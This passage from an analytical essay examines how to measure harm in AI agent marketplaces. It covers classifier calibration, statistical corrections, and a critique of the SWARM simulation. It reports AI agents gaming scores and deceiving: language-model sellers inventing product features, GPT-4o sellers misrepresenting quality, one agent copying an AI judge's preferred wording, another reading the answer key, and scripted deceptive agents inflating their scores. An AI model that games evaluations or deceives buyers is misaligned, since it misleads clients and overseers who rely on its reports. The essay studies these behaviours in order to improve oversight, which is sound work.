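Prevalence also changes which harms look serious. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates exposure to each kind of harmful content by multiplying how often a model fails to refuse requests for it by how often users make those requests. Models refused requests involving sexual content and violent extremism at similar rates, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times higher because users asked for it more.

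### Correcting a total with a checked sample

An operator who needs only the total can correct it without repairing each label. The oldest method starts from hard labels. If a classifier flags 18% of hires as harmful, some flags are false and some harmful hires have no flag. Two error rates describe this. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful hires that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless hires that it clears. The flagged share is then

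flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier flags 18% of hires and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the true rate is (0.18 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 10%. Among 1,000 hires, 100 are then harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of its 180 flags are false.

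The correction is sensitive to its inputs when harm is rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a rapid HIV test in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to above the raw 5.3%.

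Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people in a separate validation study, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate would be about 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and about −1% if two had. Edwards and colleagues explain that an estimate below 0% or above 100% means the assumed error rates can't be right for the population.

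Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language models that judge whether answers are correct. They add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the error rates and the flagged share. For a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of answers correct, about 200 hand-labelled examples narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width is adequate for comparing chatbots but too wide for measuring harm that affects 2% of hires.

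Lee and colleagues also ask why anyone with hand-labelled examples should use the judge, since the examples alone give an estimate. None of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot responses. But GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot responses.

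Their result is discouraging for rare harm. If the random sample of checks is large and sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, the variance per check is *q*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)² with the correction and *r*(1 − *r*) without the classifier, where *r* is the true harm rate. For *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, these are 0.14 and 0.09. The operator in the 18% example would do better to ignore the classifier and report the harm rate in the checked sample. If 2% of hires were harmful, the classifier would need to be right more than 98% of the time on both harmful and harmless hires to be worth using this way.

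*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of a random sample, because it keeps the sample's own harm rate and uses the classifier to refine it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method. It works directly on soft labels:

estimate = average label of all hires + average of (outcome − label) in the checked sample

Suppose the harm probabilities for 100,000 hires average 0.27. Lawyers check a random sample of 500 and find that 90 are harmful, a share of 0.18. The harm probabilities for those 500 average 0.28, which is 0.10 too high, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share of all 100,000 hires is 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.17.

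Prediction-powered inference doesn't require calibrated labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions, and better predictions make the intervals narrower. It therefore seems the best choice for an operator who can check a fresh random sample. SWARM's *p* could serve as the label even with a badly chosen *k*.

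Poor predictions can still make the interval wider than the one from hand checks alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. For example, at a true rate of 10%, the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives a variance per check of 0.094, slightly higher than the 0.090 from hand checks alone. *PPI++* solves this by weighting the predictions according to their quality. The best weight here is about 0.49, which reduces the variance to 0.055, as if the lawyers had checked about 64% more hires.

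The choice of correction changes when the only checked sample is old. Suppose lawyers checked hires when 20% were harmful, and the rate has since fallen to 2%. The same classifier flagged 26% of hires then, 6 points too many, and flags 11.6% now. Subtracting the old error gives 5.6%, almost three times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct rate, (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula has this advantage only if the classifier still flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rates as before.

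That condition can fail even when nobody changes the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked biology answers by two other models. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. The correction divides by this number, so for Gemma 3 an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of about 11 points.

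In the biology test, using one shared correction for both models reversed the comparison between them, and the confidence interval did not reflect the error. A marketplace contains agents built on many models, so an operator who wants to know which models do more harm would need to check a separate sample for each.

### How well calibrated classifiers and judges are

Researchers have mostly measured calibration on single pieces of text. An early comparison, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu et al., 2024), tested nine guard models (classifiers trained to detect unsafe content) on twelve benchmarks and found widespread overconfidence.

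Most of these studies measure the calibration of the model's *confidence* in its verdict, which is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. This can hide errors in the estimated number of harmful messages. Suppose a classifier calls 100 messages harmful and 100 harmless, each with 90% confidence. If 80 of the first hundred are harmful and none of the second are, 180 of its 200 verdicts are correct, which matches its 90% confidence. But its harm probabilities add up to 90 + 10 = 100, and only 80 messages are harmful.

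Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reports results for harmful and benign items separately, which makes errors of this kind visible. The benchmark has about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. Hu ran six general-purpose models and four guard models on them. Four of the general-purpose models show the pattern:

| Model | Calibration error | On harmful items | On benign items | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
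|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 27% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 85% | 8% |

OLMo's overall calibration error is almost the lowest in the group, but it misses more than half of the harmful items. Llama looks nearly perfect on harmful items because it flags nearly everything. Counting flags would put the share of harmful items at about 28% with OLMo and 89% with Llama, but the true share is about half.

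Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six had been heavily overconfident. Scaling didn't change the verdicts, so Llama still flagged 85% of benign items. Hu's results therefore help an operator who wants a usable confidence score and has some labelled data. They help less with counting harm, because rescaling doesn't correct a model's bias towards one answer.

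Guard models did better, with an average calibration error of 0.13 on datasets that didn't overlap with their known training data, while the general-purpose models averaged 0.205. The general-purpose models were small open models from 2024. Newer guard models have had lower errors on other datasets. LLaDA-Guard had an average error of 0.0875 in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which also found that two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 0.043 for a guard that outputs only a label, which fell to 0.015 after temperature scaling.

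The same study tested a guard that reasons in words before it answers, and 99.8% of that guard's scores were at 0 or 1, which makes them hard labels in practice. The model reaches its verdict during the reasoning, so the probability of the final word no longer reflects any doubt. An operator who replaces a simple classifier with a reasoning model could lose the soft labels without noticing, since the output is still a number between 0 and 1.

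Fitted corrections depend on the data used to fit them. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, first fitted the classifier's temperatures on a benchmark with no safe texts, where 97% of the items concerned crime. The results looked better than they were because that benchmark could not reveal false alarms. The temperatures carried over to other data only when they were fitted on a set that included safe texts. An operator who calibrates labels on past complaints would make the same mistake, because the complaints would not include hires that went well.

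The reference labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined cases in which its classifier disagreed with public benchmarks. Of the items that the benchmarks called harmful and the classifier called safe, 77% were labelling mistakes, such as harmless humour and obvious exaggeration. Of the items that the benchmarks called safe and the classifier called harmful, only 3% were labelling mistakes. The developers were judging their own product, so the 77% may be too high. But if annotators label borderline cases as harmful, a model calibrated on their labels will overstate harm and still have a low calibration error when measured against those labels.

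Language models that act as judges are overconfident too. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined 14 of them, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) got better-calibrated confidence from a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, than from asking judges how confident they were. Stated confidence can still be useful when asking is the only option. In Hu's tests, models' stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, was better calibrated than the probability of their answer for all six general-purpose models, with errors between 0.04 and 0.19.

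A correction fitted on one kind of task may not work on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether it does. A marketplace that sells both legal summaries and computer code should therefore check samples of each.

All these tests use material that annotators could label by reading it. Annotators would label the wrong summary in the contract example as harmless, because the mistake shows only when the summary is compared with the contract. A guard model with a calibration error of 0.015 on unsafe messages could be much worse at estimating the probability that a hire did harm.

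### Consistency

SWARM includes a measure, the *illusion delta*, that could be mistaken for a calibration check. It is the average *p* of accepted interactions minus the agreement between replays, which is 1 minus the average rate at which repeated runs of the same decision disagree. According to the SWARM project page, the average *p* represents how good the system looks, and the agreement represents how consistent it really is. A high delta is meant to identify a "fluent but fragile" system, and a low delta a stable one.

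The illusion delta is the average *p* minus the agreement across replays, and neither involves an outcome. If the agent that misreads indemnification clauses makes the same mistake in every replay, agreement is 1. With an average *p* of 0.85, the delta is −0.15, which counts as stable even though the agent is reliably wrong. If a planner picks at random among five equally good translators, agreement is 0.2. With the same average *p*, the delta is 0.65, although the choice makes no difference to the client.

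The two parts are also on different scales. Since *p* can't exceed 0.88 when *k* = 2, a perfectly consistent system always has a delta of −0.12 or lower.

In Hu's data, Llama consistently erred on benign items, flagging about 85% of them in each of three runs with different random seeds. The models' error rates varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.012, as one would expect when a model always picks its most likely answer.

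Replays can still reveal some errors. If two runs give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one answer must be wrong, so an agent that gives opposite answers in 30% of paired runs is wrong at least 15% of the time. Runs that always agree can have any error rate from 0 to 100%. Hu used agreement among five sampled answers to decide which items a person should review, and found that agreement identified the models' mistakes less well than the probabilities of their answers did.

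## What simulated agent populations showed

Aiersilan and Savitt used SWARM to test how rules such as taxes, audits and freezes affect a population of simulated agents. Their main result is that strict rules cut welfare by 40% and left the toxicity rate unchanged. However, they also changed the agents and the payoffs in that comparison. The runs in which they changed one rule at a time suggest that freezing agents lowered the toxicity rate and taxing them raised it.

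### The simulated market

Each of the seven scenarios has five to ten agents, which propose interactions to one another and accept or reject these proposals. A run lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps. Aiersilan and Savitt ran every scenario with five random seeds, the numbers that determine all the chance events in a run.

In the main experiments, the agents follow scripts. Honest agents score about 0.8 for task progress on the scale from −1 to 1 and need almost no rework. Opportunistic agents average 0.4, with far more variation and about one round of rework per job. Adversarial agents make negative progress and collect many rejections. Deceptive agents make almost no progress but keep engagement high and rework low. A few scenarios add other types, such as cautious agents and agents that aim for scores close to the freeze limit.

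SWARM's formula can give a deceptive agent nearly the same *p* as an honest one. A deceptive agent with no progress, no rework, no rejections and an engagement signal of 0.8 gets a score of 0.56 and *p* = 0.75, while honest agents average *p* = 0.742. Since SWARM also computes payoffs from *p*, that interaction has an expected surplus of 1.26 in the baseline scenario, although the agent did nothing useful. Aiersilan and Savitt report no comparison between *p* and the true value *v*, so an agent that inflates its *p* makes both the toxicity rate and the welfare figure look better.

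SWARM has seven governance measures:

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Transaction tax | Takes a percentage of the payment in each interaction |
| Circuit breaker | Freezes an agent for some epochs when its recent toxicity rate or its number of violations passes a limit |
| Reputation decay | Shrinks every agent's reputation by a fixed fraction after each epoch |
| Random audits | Check a random share of interactions and fine violations |
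| Harm charge | Bills each agent for a share, ρ, of the expected harm to outsiders |
| Staking | Requires a deposit, part of which an agent loses after a violation |
| Collusion detection | Penalises pairs of agents that deal with each other unusually often |

### Strict rules against no rules

The headline result compares the baseline scenario, which has no governance, with the strict one. They differ in much more than the rules:

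| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a beneficial interaction (*s*⁺) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful one (*s*⁻) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harm to outsiders (*h*) | 2 | 3 |
| Weight of reputation in payoffs | 1 | 1.5 |
| Transaction tax | None | 10% |
| Freeze threshold | None | 0.35 |
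| Share of interactions audited | None | 25% |
| Reputation lost per epoch | None | 15% |
| **Toxicity rate** | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| **Welfare** | 181.38 | 108.50 |

Aiersilan and Savitt call the difference in welfare the "cost of governance". But the strict scenario adds an adversarial agent and a second opportunistic one, so the share of agents that aren't honest rises from 40% to 57%. That population would probably have a higher toxicity rate without any rules, so the equal rates could mean that the rules worked.

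The payoffs have the opposite effect. At a toxicity rate of 0.300, the two agents in an interaction have a combined expected gain of 1.1 in the baseline and 1.3 in the strict scenario, before taxes and other adjustments. The natural control would be to run the strict scenario's agents and payoffs with all the rules switched off, but the paper doesn't include that run.

### Changing one rule at a time

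The paper does include runs that vary a single rule and keep everything else fixed. They seem to use the strict scenario, because they give exactly its welfare of 108.50 whenever the varied rule is at its strict setting. For three of the rules, the results at the two ends of the range were:

| Rule | Range | Toxicity rate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% to 30% | 0.2936 to 0.3131 | 136.15 to 72.40 |
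| Random audits | 0% to 50% of interactions | 0.2985 to 0.2998 | 111.89 to 106.74 |
| Reputation decay | 0% to 30% per epoch | 0.2922 to 0.3032 | 117.72 to 108.16 |

The tax nearly halved welfare and slightly raised the toxicity rate. Aiersilan and Savitt call it "a pure deadweight loss", which in economics means value that nobody receives. That overstates the loss if the welfare figure is the sum of the agents' payoffs, because somebody collects the tax. A marketplace operator could spend the revenue on checking more hires. The size of the effect also depends on the setup. A 15% tax lowered welfare by 27% here but by only 15% in a separate set of runs, from 165.1 to 140.0.

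Audits had almost no effect. The simplest explanation is that the agents' scripts have no response to fines, so fines can't deter them. Aiersilan and Savitt write in their list of limitations that the agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties". They suggest two other explanations, that even rare audits may already deter as much as audits can, or that the fines are too small. The first doesn't fit the data, because the toxicity rate was just as low with no audits.

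Their claim that reputation decay "demotivates" cooperative agents has the same problem. These agents have no motivation. Reputation is a term in the payoff formula, so shrinking it lowers welfare even if every agent behaves exactly as before.

Freezing agents had the largest effect on the toxicity rate:

| Freeze threshold | Toxicity rate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.3347 | 38.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.2996 | 108.50 |
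| 0.50 | 0.3327 | 143.88 |
| 0.65 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced the toxicity rate by 0.027, about four times the standard error of the difference. It also reduced welfare by 26%. One would expect this trade-off from a safety measure, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that strict governance reduces welfare without improving safety.

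A threshold of 0.20 was worse on both counts. It had the highest toxicity rate of the five thresholds in Aiersilan and Savitt's table, although they write that thresholds this low bring "minimal toxicity gains". The rate is probably high because honest agents have an average harm probability of 0.258, so a threshold of 0.20 freezes them too. But a deceptive agent with a harm probability of 0.25 would stay below a threshold of 0.35.

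These runs allow a rough estimate of the missing control. If the effects are additive, removing the tax, audits and decay and raising the freeze threshold to 0.80 would give a welfare of about 187 and a toxicity rate of about 0.312. On that estimate, the rules reduced welfare by about 42%, close to the headline figure, and lowered the toxicity rate by about 0.012. The rules may interact, so only an actual run of the control could establish their combined effect.

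The toxicity rate can also look normal in a market that has stopped working. In the "adversarial red team" scenario, four of the eight agents are adversarial, and two of those behave well briefly after a freeze so that they can return. The market shut down partway through, the later epochs had no interactions, and welfare ended at 110.12. The toxicity rate was still 0.308, barely above the baseline's 0.300, because it covers only interactions that took place.

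The SWARM package page describes a "phase transition", a sudden collapse once adversarial agents make up 37.5% to 50% of the population. Those figures match the shares of adversarial agents in the paper's collusion scenario (three of eight) and red-team scenario (four of eight). If the range comes from comparing scenarios like these, it has the same weakness as the headline result, because the scenarios also differ in their payoffs and rules. A better test would add adversarial agents one at a time.

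### Charging agents for harm

Aiersilan and Savitt also varied the harm charge, in a setup with higher welfare than the baseline scenario:

| Share charged to each agent (ρ) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rate | 0.3150 | 0.3150 | 0.3150 | 0.3150 | 0.3150 | 0.3150 |
| Welfare | 262.14 | 229.18 | 163.24 | 97.32 | 31.38 | −67.51 |

The design guarantees this pattern because neither the signals used to compute *p* nor the agents' scripts depend on the charge. The same agents therefore make the same deals at every level of ρ, and even the variation in the toxicity rate between seeds is identical in all six columns. Only the size of the charge changes, so welfare falls in a straight line, by about 33 for every 0.1 added to ρ.

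Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the charge is subtracted from the payoffs and doesn't change the quality of interactions, and they attribute the collapse in welfare to the lack of adaptive agents. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether charging for harm would make real agents more careful.

They also conclude that full internalization makes the system unsustainable, since welfare is negative at ρ = 1. But at ρ = 1 SWARM's equations count the harm twice by subtracting all of it from each agent's payoff, and the results fit this reading. If the harm is counted twice, the total fall in welfare of about 330 implies roughly 260 accepted interactions. These would produce a surplus of about 276 before taxes and other adjustments, which is close to the reported 262. If the harm were counted only once, the same fall would imply about 520 interactions and twice the surplus.

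Welfare is still positive, at 97, in the ρ = 0.5 column, which charges the harm exactly once. That figure is a reasonable estimate of the market's value to everyone in all six columns, because the agents gain 262 and outsiders lose about 165 whatever the charge is. The charge only determines how much of that loss appears in the agents' accounts.

### The purity paradox

Leaving outsiders' losses out of total welfare can make a harmful population look better than an honest one. The SWARM project page reports a "purity paradox" in which populations with 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. The page calls this "a measurement artifact of externality pricing" and says it disappears when ρ is at least 0.5. Honest populations then do 43% better, a result based on 21 configurations.

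This can happen with the baseline payoffs if, for example, an honest population makes 100 deals with *p* = 0.8 and a mixed population makes 270 deals with *p* = 0.6.

| | Honest population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 100 | 270 |
| Surplus per deal | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Total surplus for the agents | 140 | 216 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 40 | 216 |
| Value to everyone | 100 | 0 |

The mixed population's agents gain 54% more than the honest population's, but outsiders lose everything that the agents gain. The welfare figure includes only the agents' surplus at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.5 it also subtracts the harm to outsiders, and the honest population has higher welfare.

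The strict scenario's welfare figures also appear to omit losses to outsiders, since the paper mentions a harm charge for only one of the seven scenarios, and it isn't this one. If taxes and reputation are ignored, a welfare of 147 at the freeze threshold of 0.80 implies about 123 deals and an expected loss to outsiders of about 121. At 0.35, a welfare of 108.50 implies about 83 deals and a loss of about 75. Subtracting these losses leaves a total value to everyone of about 26 with the looser threshold and 34 with the stricter one. The difference of 8 is small compared with the variation between seeds, so it doesn't prove that the freezes were worthwhile, but the 26% fall in welfare can't be taken as their net harm to society.

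### Agents that respond to the rules

In a companion experiment using Mesa, a general toolkit for simulating agents, Aiersilan and Savitt combined an adaptive acceptance threshold with a harm charge of ρ = 1. The toxicity rate was 34% lower and welfare was 137% higher than with a fixed threshold.

The rise in welfare is unsurprising. At ρ = 1 a deal is profitable only if *p* is above 0.71, so any agent that learns to refuse unprofitable deals avoids the losses that produced the −67. The reported effect size is large, at 11.3 standard deviations, but simulations of the same market vary little from run to run, so even a modest change can be many standard deviations. The paper gives the changes only as percentages, without the starting levels.

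A stricter threshold can also lower the toxicity rate without any agent behaving better, because the worst proposals no longer count. Aiersilan and Savitt write that welfare recovered substantially when they introduced agents that improve their work after a rejection, and that these agents did better than non-adaptive ones at every level of the harm charge. This is stronger evidence for harm charges because the agents had to change their behavior.

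Other simulations have found that a charge changes behavior when agents can choose a new strategy, which SWARM's scripted agents could not do. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) models households that can farm or fish, and charges them for a share of the social costs they cause. For each charge, the researchers worked out the equilibrium, in which no household could gain by changing only its own strategy. The economy collapsed into a single activity when there was no charge, but sustained both farming and fishing when households paid 25% or 100% of the social cost.

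Language-model agents respond to incentives as well, though not always without help. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had models write product listings in competition with one another. Told to be honest but under pressure to win sales, the models still invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings. The platform couldn't check the claims. It saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowered a seller's reputation by

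penalty = *c* × (1 + λ*r*) × (complaint rate − τ)

whenever the complaint rate was above τ. Here *r* is the seller's current reputation, *c* sets the overall strength, and λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, whose buyers are less likely to notice a false claim.

The sellers invented far fewer features when lying lost them sales than when it had no penalty. Yang and colleagues got this effect by adding a short note to a seller's prompt after its reputation fell, reminding it to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. A marketplace operator who introduced a harm charge might therefore also need to make sure that agents connect the charge with what they did.

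The allowance τ addresses a problem with SWARM's harm charge, which falls on honest agents too. An honest SWARM agent has an average harm probability of 0.258, so with *h* = 2 and ρ = 0.5 it loses about 0.26 per interaction for harm it may not have done. Yang and colleagues set τ just above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so honest sellers should face no charge. They estimate that rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if honest sellers are common enough.

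Good rules can also raise welfare. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers chose the true quality of their goods and the quality they advertised. When only a public reputation restrained them, they misrepresented quality. In the other version, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which went to the buyer, minus a fee, if the claim proved false. This version had less deception and higher welfare.

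This comparison is better than SWARM's headline one because the model and the basic features of the market stayed the same. Lei and colleagues could also measure deception directly, because the simulator stored the true quality of every item. Unlike many real buyers, theirs learned an item's true quality after buying it and won every justified challenge. The planner that bought the wrong legal summary, for example, would never have challenged the purchase.

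Two further studies suggest that small details of the rules matter. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) changed only the trading rules in markets of language-model agents, and found that prices, quantities, efficiency and the division of the gains all changed. In one experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents drew on a shared resource under a fixed limit. Telling them the limit changed how much they requested, although the limit stayed the same. Announcing a limit to a scripted agent makes no difference unless somebody has written a response to it.

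### SWARM's runs with language models

Aiersilan and Savitt also ran SWARM with three sets of language models to see whether its measures carry over from scripted agents. The samples were small, and the models all date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

In the first set, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents. Their average payoff was almost the same (0.544 compared with 0.551), and their average *p* was 0.752. This shows that the software can score interactions between language models. Aiersilan and Savitt take it as a sign that SWARM evaluates both kinds of agent consistently, but similar values of *p* are evidence of similar conduct only if *p* tracks conduct equally well for both, which nobody checked. If the two kinds of agent had the same acceptance rate, the language models would have caused about eight times as much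 expected harm in total, at almost the same toxicity rate.

The second set tested whether hostile instructions could make Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behave worse. Over 54 episodes, none of 19 statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the models' safety training was robust, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even with all 54 episodes split evenly into two groups, an effect would have to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of passing the correction's strictest step. Oddly, agents with explicit safety instructions had slightly higher toxicity rates.

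In the third set, GPT-4o Mini traded in a market with deceptive agents and rejected about 73 of 80 opportunities. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as the rational caution that Akerlof's theory predicts for buyers in a market full of lemons. The model could also reject nearly everything, whether or not the other agents are deceptive. Running it in a market of honest agents would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

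Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that limited budgets kept these samples small and that the results may not generalise to more complex models. As of December 2026, SWARM appears to have no independent replication or published critique, and the other papers listed on its package page come from the project itself. A replication would be easy because the code is public, a given seed always produces the same run, and the main experiments ran on a MacBook Air. Anyone with a laptop could run the strict scenario with its rules switched off.

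## How the proxy drifts and how agents exploit it

A calibration check describes only the period it covers. Lawyers might find in March that 10% of hires with a harm probability of 0.1 were harmful, but by October the share could be 25%. *Proxy drift* is this kind of change in how well a proxy tracks the ground truth.

### Four kinds of change

Four changes could explain the rise from 10% to 25%. The mix of hires may have shifted, perhaps from translations, where the label works well, to legal summaries, where it works badly. Agents may have adapted to the score, for example by sending friendly follow-up messages because engagement counts toward it. The operator may have replaced or retrained the scoring model. Or the operator may have revised the definition of harm, so that it now includes charging $122 for data that would cost $100 under competition.

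To tell these apart, the operator needs a stored sample of March hires with the lawyers' verdicts, and a new random sample from October.

| Change | March hires, scored again | March hires, checked again | October hires, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of hires | Same scores | Same verdicts | Same harm at each score within each kind of hire, but different proportions of each kind |
| Agents adapt | Same scores | Same verdicts | More harm at the same score within one kind of hire |
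| New scoring model | Different scores | Same verdicts | Scores jump on the day of the change |
| New definition | Same scores | Different verdicts | Harm at each score jumps on the day of the change |

The first two are the hardest to distinguish. If sellers who faked engagement from the start had replaced honest ones, the October sample would look as if agents had adapted. Following the same sellers over time would show whether individual sellers had changed their behavior. Another sign of adaptation is bunching, where many more agents than before end up just inside a limit the operator announced.

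### A sudden change in the mix

The mix can change within days when many agents follow the same instructions. This happened on Moltbook, a social network where every participant is an AI agent. The agents fetch an instruction file from the platform every 30 minutes and follow it, so one edit can reach all active agents almost at once. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of the platform's files to date six changes and compared activity before and after each.

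On February 25, 2026, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible, and relaxed its advice against following many accounts. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main community rose from 15.1% in the week before to 53.1% in the week after. Across the platform, daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. These figures imply about five times as many flagged posts per day.

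Suppose half of cryptocurrency posts and 10% of other posts are harmful. The harmful share of the main community would then have risen from 16% to 31% in a week, even though neither kind of post became more harmful. A label that ignored the topic could stay at 0.16 and miss about half the harm. A label that accounted for the topic would stay calibrated.

Nobody can say how much each edit contributed, because both took effect together and there was no comparison group. An earlier change also shows why the operator needs counts as well as shares. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from the main community on February 14, such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by about 79% and that most of the drop was part of a general decline in posting.

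Instructions can also change what a signal means. Moltbook had long recommended upvoting good posts, with little effect. Around March 1 it made upvoting an explicit step in the agents' routine, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The increase is small and based on four days of data, but an operator using upvotes to measure quality would have recorded an improvement that may have come only from the new instruction.

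### Goodhart's law

When agents adapt to a score, they tend to push it in the direction that benefits them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four ways this can happen.

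The *regressional* form comes from noise. If a seller's score is its true quality plus random error, the highest scorers tend to be lucky as well as good. When quality and error vary equally and both follow bell curves, sellers who score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point above average in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this. However, calibration removes its effect on averages as long as buyers choose using only the label.

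The *extremal* form arises when selection reaches cases unlike those used to test the proxy. If the lawyers checked only hires with engagement between −0.3 and 0.3, their results may not apply to a seller with engagement of 1.

In the *causal* form, the operator breaks the link between the proxy and quality by changing the proxy directly. If an operator limits every client to one round of rework, rework will fall, but the summaries won't be any better.

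The *adversarial* form involves somebody else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. Calibrating on past hires does not protect against any of the last three forms, because each changes the relationship the lawyers measured.

### How a useless agent gets a good score

The deceptive agent in Aiersilan and Savitt's simulations is an adversarial case. If it makes no task progress, needs no rework, gets no rejections and has full engagement, SWARM's formula gives

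score = 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

and *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)) = 0.77. The contract summary that a planner sent back once and then accepted had *p* = 0.73. The formula therefore ranks an agent that did nothing above one that did most of the job and corrected its work.

Two-thirds of the deceptive agent's score comes from the absence of complaints, and the rest comes from engagement. Raising engagement from 0 to 1 adds as much to the score as raising task progress from 0 to 0.5, and writing a few friendly messages probably takes less work than completing half of a legal summary. A market of only such agents would have a toxicity rate of 0.23, lower than the 0.300 in SWARM's baseline scenario.

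More weight on task progress helps in this example. With the heaviest weighting that Aiersilan and Savitt tried, the deceptive agent gets 0.60 and the honest one 0.80. But that weighting also increases the gain from faking progress. A false report of 0.8 would raise the deceptive agent's *p* by 0.24, compared with 0.09 under the default weights. The better fix is a measure of progress that the seller can't influence.

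Language models already exploit scores like this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) cautioned that its results were unlikely to capture adversarial effects because models were not yet capable enough, and that this could change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving agent raised its score by copying the wording that an AI judge preferred, but its precision at finding defects did not change. Another agent read the answer key, which the researchers noticed because the test happened to include a case that no agent could pass without cheating.

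### Whether soft labels resist gaming

Aiersilan and Savitt argue that binary thresholds create boundaries that agents can exploit, and that soft labels expose gaming that such thresholds miss. Part of their evidence is a scenario with three "threshold dancers", agents that adjust their behavior to stay just within the freeze limit, alongside two honest agents and three cautious ones. The toxicity rate was 0.353, and no run met the scenario's success criteria, but welfare was 354.80, the highest of the seven scenarios.

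However, SWARM already sets its limit for freezing an agent on a soft score, the agent's average harm probability. Freezing is a yes-or-no decision, so it has a cutoff even when it is based on a probability.

The paper is also inconsistent about the limit, which is 0.80 in the set-up tables but about 0.35 in the discussion. According to the appendix, the dancers keep *p* itself just above the limit, which at 0.80 would mean a harm probability of only about 0.20.

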